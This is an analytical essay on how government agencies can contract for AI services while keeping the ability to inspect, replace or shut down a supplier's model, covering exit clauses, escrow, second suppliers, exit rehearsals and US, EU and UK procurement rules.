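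The supplier must also report any change that makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards, within seven days of identifying the problem. If a supplier updates a model on 1 March, identifies the problem on 20 March and reports it on 27 March, a benefits agency that handles 10,000 cases a day would by then have put 260,000 cases through the worse model.

Agencies that buy through an integrator get less protection. If another company controls the model's retirement, the integrator only has to pass on the notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide the successor. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that took all five business days would have given its customers 54 days' notice.

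An agency can also fix the price of the supplier's help with leaving, such as engineers' time and continued service during the changeover. It should do this while suppliers are still competing for the contract, because a supplier that has already lost the work has little reason to offer a good price. In the earlier hypothetical example, switching would cost the agency $30 million, so its supplier could charge up to $6.9 million a year more than a rival over five years. Each $1 million off the switching cost lowers that limit by about $231,000 a year ($1 million divided by the annuity factor of 4.33). Exit help that cuts the switching cost by $5 million could therefore save the agency up to about $1.2 million a year, even if it never leaves. The help is worth much less if the contract promises only "reasonable assistance", or if the supplier goes bankrupt.

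The right to shut a system down is easy to write into a contract, but an agency without a fallback cannot use it for long, because its backlog will grow. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause lets the government suspend use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the performance problems. An agency that stops using a system may also recover little of its costs. If it ends an order because the supplier broke the terms, the supplier owes at most 25% of the order's value towards decommissioning the system, or $5 million on a $20 million order.

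### Why escrow helps little

Under a software escrow agreement, a supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases the code to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This can work well for an ordinary program that the customer's engineers can build and run themselves.

A closed AI model is much harder to run from a deposit. The customer would need the weights, the software that runs them, and the filters, instructions and search tools around them. It would also need a lot of specialised chips. Most of the engineers who know how to run the model well work for the supplier. The supplier would have to replace the deposit every few months as it released new models. Developers would also be reluctant to deposit their weights for fear of theft.

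The usual conditions for releasing a model's weights may not cover the events that worry governments most. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government ordered it to, not because it was bankrupt or abandoning the model. An agency could negotiate broader conditions, but a government that can order a company to suspend a model could probably also block the release of its weights.

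Escrow is more useful for the software around the model. An integrator could deposit the code for the agency's data connections, permissions and workflows, which runs on ordinary computers and might take months to rewrite. The agency should have somebody build a working system from the deposit at least once. Otherwise it may not discover a missing file until it needs the system.

### In the design

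A common interface to several companies' models makes any one of them easier to replace, but it may not support features that only one model offers. If programmers bypass the interface to use those features, they become dependent on that model again.

A second source is a rival supplier that can take over at short notice. A senior GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing themselves to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that Google overtook. Signing contracts with several companies is not enough, as the Pentagon found when it wanted to drop Claude. The second supplier needs to have security approval, be connected to the agency's records and already do some of the work. The benefits agency, for example, might give it 500 of each day's 10,000 cases.

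An agency that keeps a second supplier would pay for two integrations and two approvals, and its staff would have to learn what mistakes each system makes. Suppose this cost $1 million a year and reduced the cost of switching from $30 million to $24 million. The most the main supplier could overcharge would fall by about $1.4 million a year. The second supplier could therefore pay for itself even if no emergency forced a switch, but only if the main supplier had been overcharging by close to the maximum. A small agency might spend more on the second integration than it could ever save.

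An open-weight fallback protects the agency if a supplier withdraws its service, but it requires extra hardware and gives weaker results on difficult work. It may also fail when needed if nobody has tested it for a year.

US rules limit the choice of open models. GSA's March draft would have banned all foreign AI, including the strong Chinese open models. Under the final clause, contractors need not pass its rules on foreign control down to fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights. Most of the strongest open models do not get this exemption because only their weights are public.

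An agency with its own test suite can use it to find faults, compare replacements and decide whether to stop a system. If two examiners each spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 past cases, preparing the suite would take 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. The agency needs to update the suite whenever the rules change, and the suite becomes much less useful if the supplier sees the answers.

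The agency should also be able to run its test suite without a supplier's tools. OpenAI scheduled its testing service, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026, the same day Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire. Anyone who relied on both had to rebuild their tests just when they needed those tests to choose a new model.

### Rehearsing the exit

An exit rehearsal tests whether another system can take over. The agency might export one office's records, load them into the other system and have the staff work with it for a week. It could then estimate the cost and length of a move from measurements instead of guesses. For example, the Navy's estimate that leaving Azure would cost $80 million would be more convincing if one of the fifteen organisations on the platform had rehearsed leaving.

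The agency pays for two services during the rehearsal and has to protect an extra copy of its records. The results will be misleading if managers choose the easiest office, or if the supplier lends its best engineers for the week. Even a realistic rehearsal is of little use if nobody fixes the problems that come up.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently. M-25-22 has no such requirement. It advises agencies to plan the transfer of their data once they have decided not to extend a contract, which is too late for a complicated system.

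### What the official texts require

| Text | Status | Inspect | Replace | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (US, April 2025) | Binding on most federal agencies | Contracts must allow regular testing | Contracts must address lock-in, but agencies choose how | Agencies should set criteria for ending use, where practicable |
| GSA's clause (US, final version, 2026) | Mandatory in GSA's new contracts for systems based on language models | Government may test the live system | Early access to successor models, on reasonable efforts | Government may suspend use at any time |
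| Model contractual clauses for AI (EU, March 2025) | Voluntary | Documentation, logs and audits | Supplier hands over data sets | For high-risk systems, staff must be able to interrupt the system |
| British guidance | Mostly advisory | Advice against systems nobody can explain | Advice against lock-in; a template contract with an exit plan | Left mainly to the contract |

M-25-22 is stricter about which subjects a contract must cover than about how much protection it must provide. Agencies must include terms on lock-in, such as portability, knowledge transfer and rights to code and models produced under the contract, but these terms "can vary". Agencies must also prohibit suppliers from training commercially available AI on non-public government data without explicit consent, but they need only consider requiring advance notice of new AI features.

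The memo exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. GSA's final clause fills part of this gap by expressly covering document tools in which a language model is a material feature. Neither the memo nor the clause would have governed the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks, which led to the most serious dispute so far.

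GSA's clause changed a good deal before it took effect. The March draft licensed the government to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. The June draft dropped the ban on refusals, according to *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley. GSA's notice accompanying that draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open how the agency would bring the clause into force.

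Suppliers including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the clause, and one complaint was that it might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, said the duties that contractors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. A developer that posts a model for anyone to download may not know that a contractor is using it. The final version requires contractors to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

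GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its own buying rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials may add the clause to existing contracts. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another note by Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept with a click. This helps agencies because suppliers' standard terms often govern commercial purchases.

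Public buyers can attach the EU's template clauses for AI to a contract. There is a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses mainly cover the duties in the AI Act and leave out intellectual property, payment and liability, so a buyer must separately negotiate several of the terms that most affect lock-in. The Data Act's switching rules apply whether or not the buyer asks for them.

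Britain's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) tell buyers to "Avoid Black Box algorithms and vendor lock in", but do not require particular contract terms. The government's Model Services Contract, a template for complex services, goes further on exits than either US text. The supplier has to write an exit plan early in the contract and keep it up to date. The Procurement Act 2023 normally requires contracts worth more than £5 million to have at least three performance indicators, which might help a buyer decide when to leave.

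### Are agencies using these protections?

There is little evidence, and most of it predates the new rules. GAO found that none of the four departments whose purchases it examined required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. M-25-22 had directed GSA to create a shared collection of tools and contract language, but the four departments were not prepared to contribute lessons to it. Officials told GAO they had been left to work out how to buy AI on their own. Some officials at Veterans Affairs considered the department's standard AI contract language outdated and wanted a government-wide version. All four departments accepted GAO's recommendation to collect these lessons.

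Experience seems to improve contracts. The early contracts for the Pentagon's Maven programme lacked clear requirements, so officials could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. Officials have since added performance requirements for the models. GSA reused terms that had worked in earlier AI purchases when it set up USAi, and tested several products for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts.

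We do not know how often agencies enforce exit and audit clauses. Kim and Kesari's study of state AI contracts covers the contracts' terms, not what happens after signing. GSA's final clause has been mandatory for less than two months.

USAi is some of the better evidence for a common interface, because its users still had other models after GSA suspended Claude. But the suspension also showed that one central decision can remove a model from every agency on the platform, including those that were happy with it.

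The Pentagon's move from Claude to several models should also make it easier to drop any one developer, but Maven's users reach all of these models through Palantir's platform.

### Objections and replies

Using several suppliers costs more, and they may still fail at the same time. If two models are each unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each model's failures come from a cloud they share, both are down about 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often. An agency can reduce this risk by asking where each model runs, and can limit the cost by keeping a second source only for services that must keep running, which probably excludes a chatbot that drafts memos.

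A common interface can itself become hard to leave, especially if it stores conversations, permissions and workflows. Government ownership helps because GSA has no shareholders who would profit from raising USAi's prices. But USAi is no longer free, and its users depend on GSA's choice of models. An agency can protect itself by keeping its records, prompts and tests outside the interface and occasionally connecting to a model directly.

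Small public bodies, such as town councils, have too little bargaining power to make a large developer rewrite its contract, but they may be able to join a purchase that already includes good terms. GSA planned to add its clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of approved suppliers, in November 2026. Small federal agencies that order from the schedule would then get terms they could not have negotiated themselves. However, GSA's March draft let agencies and suppliers revise the portability and model-change provisions for each order, so a supplier could have pressed a small agency to give them up.

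Demanding terms may also drive suppliers away, leaving agencies with fewer alternatives. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw improvements in GSA's final clause but warned that parts of it could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Industry groups have an interest in lighter requirements, but the warning is plausible for small companies that cannot afford lawyers to check their compliance. Agencies could reserve the most expensive requirements for systems that would be hard to replace.

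Jessica Tillipman, who calls the US approach "regulation by contract", argues that many of these questions should not be settled in contracts. A contract binds only the agency and the company, which can negotiate and change it without public debate. OpenAI, for example, amended its Pentagon agreement within days of announcing it, after a public backlash, and its chief executive published the new wording on social media. Under the amendment, the system shall not be "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, but Tillipman points out that this may not cover information about Americans that the system collects incidentally.

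Contract terms are also hard to enforce. A supplier that thinks the government has broken them may have to wait months or years for a ruling. It might be able to end the contract, but that would not undo the use it objected to. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

Her argument is mainly about what the government may do with AI, but it also applies to exit and audit terms. GSA can withdraw its clause without asking Congress. Officials can also use a right to inspect for political ends. The March draft required AI to avoid "ideological dogmas", and the final version still lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject suppliers whose models produce content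 they dislike.

Legislation would give agencies more durable rights. The EU's Data Act protects both small towns and national ministries, and neither has to negotiate for it. But a general law cannot specify how to export a particular agency's case records, which system should take over or what the supplier may charge for helping. Congress could, for example, require a tested exit plan for any AI system that decides claims for public benefits and leave those details to the contract.
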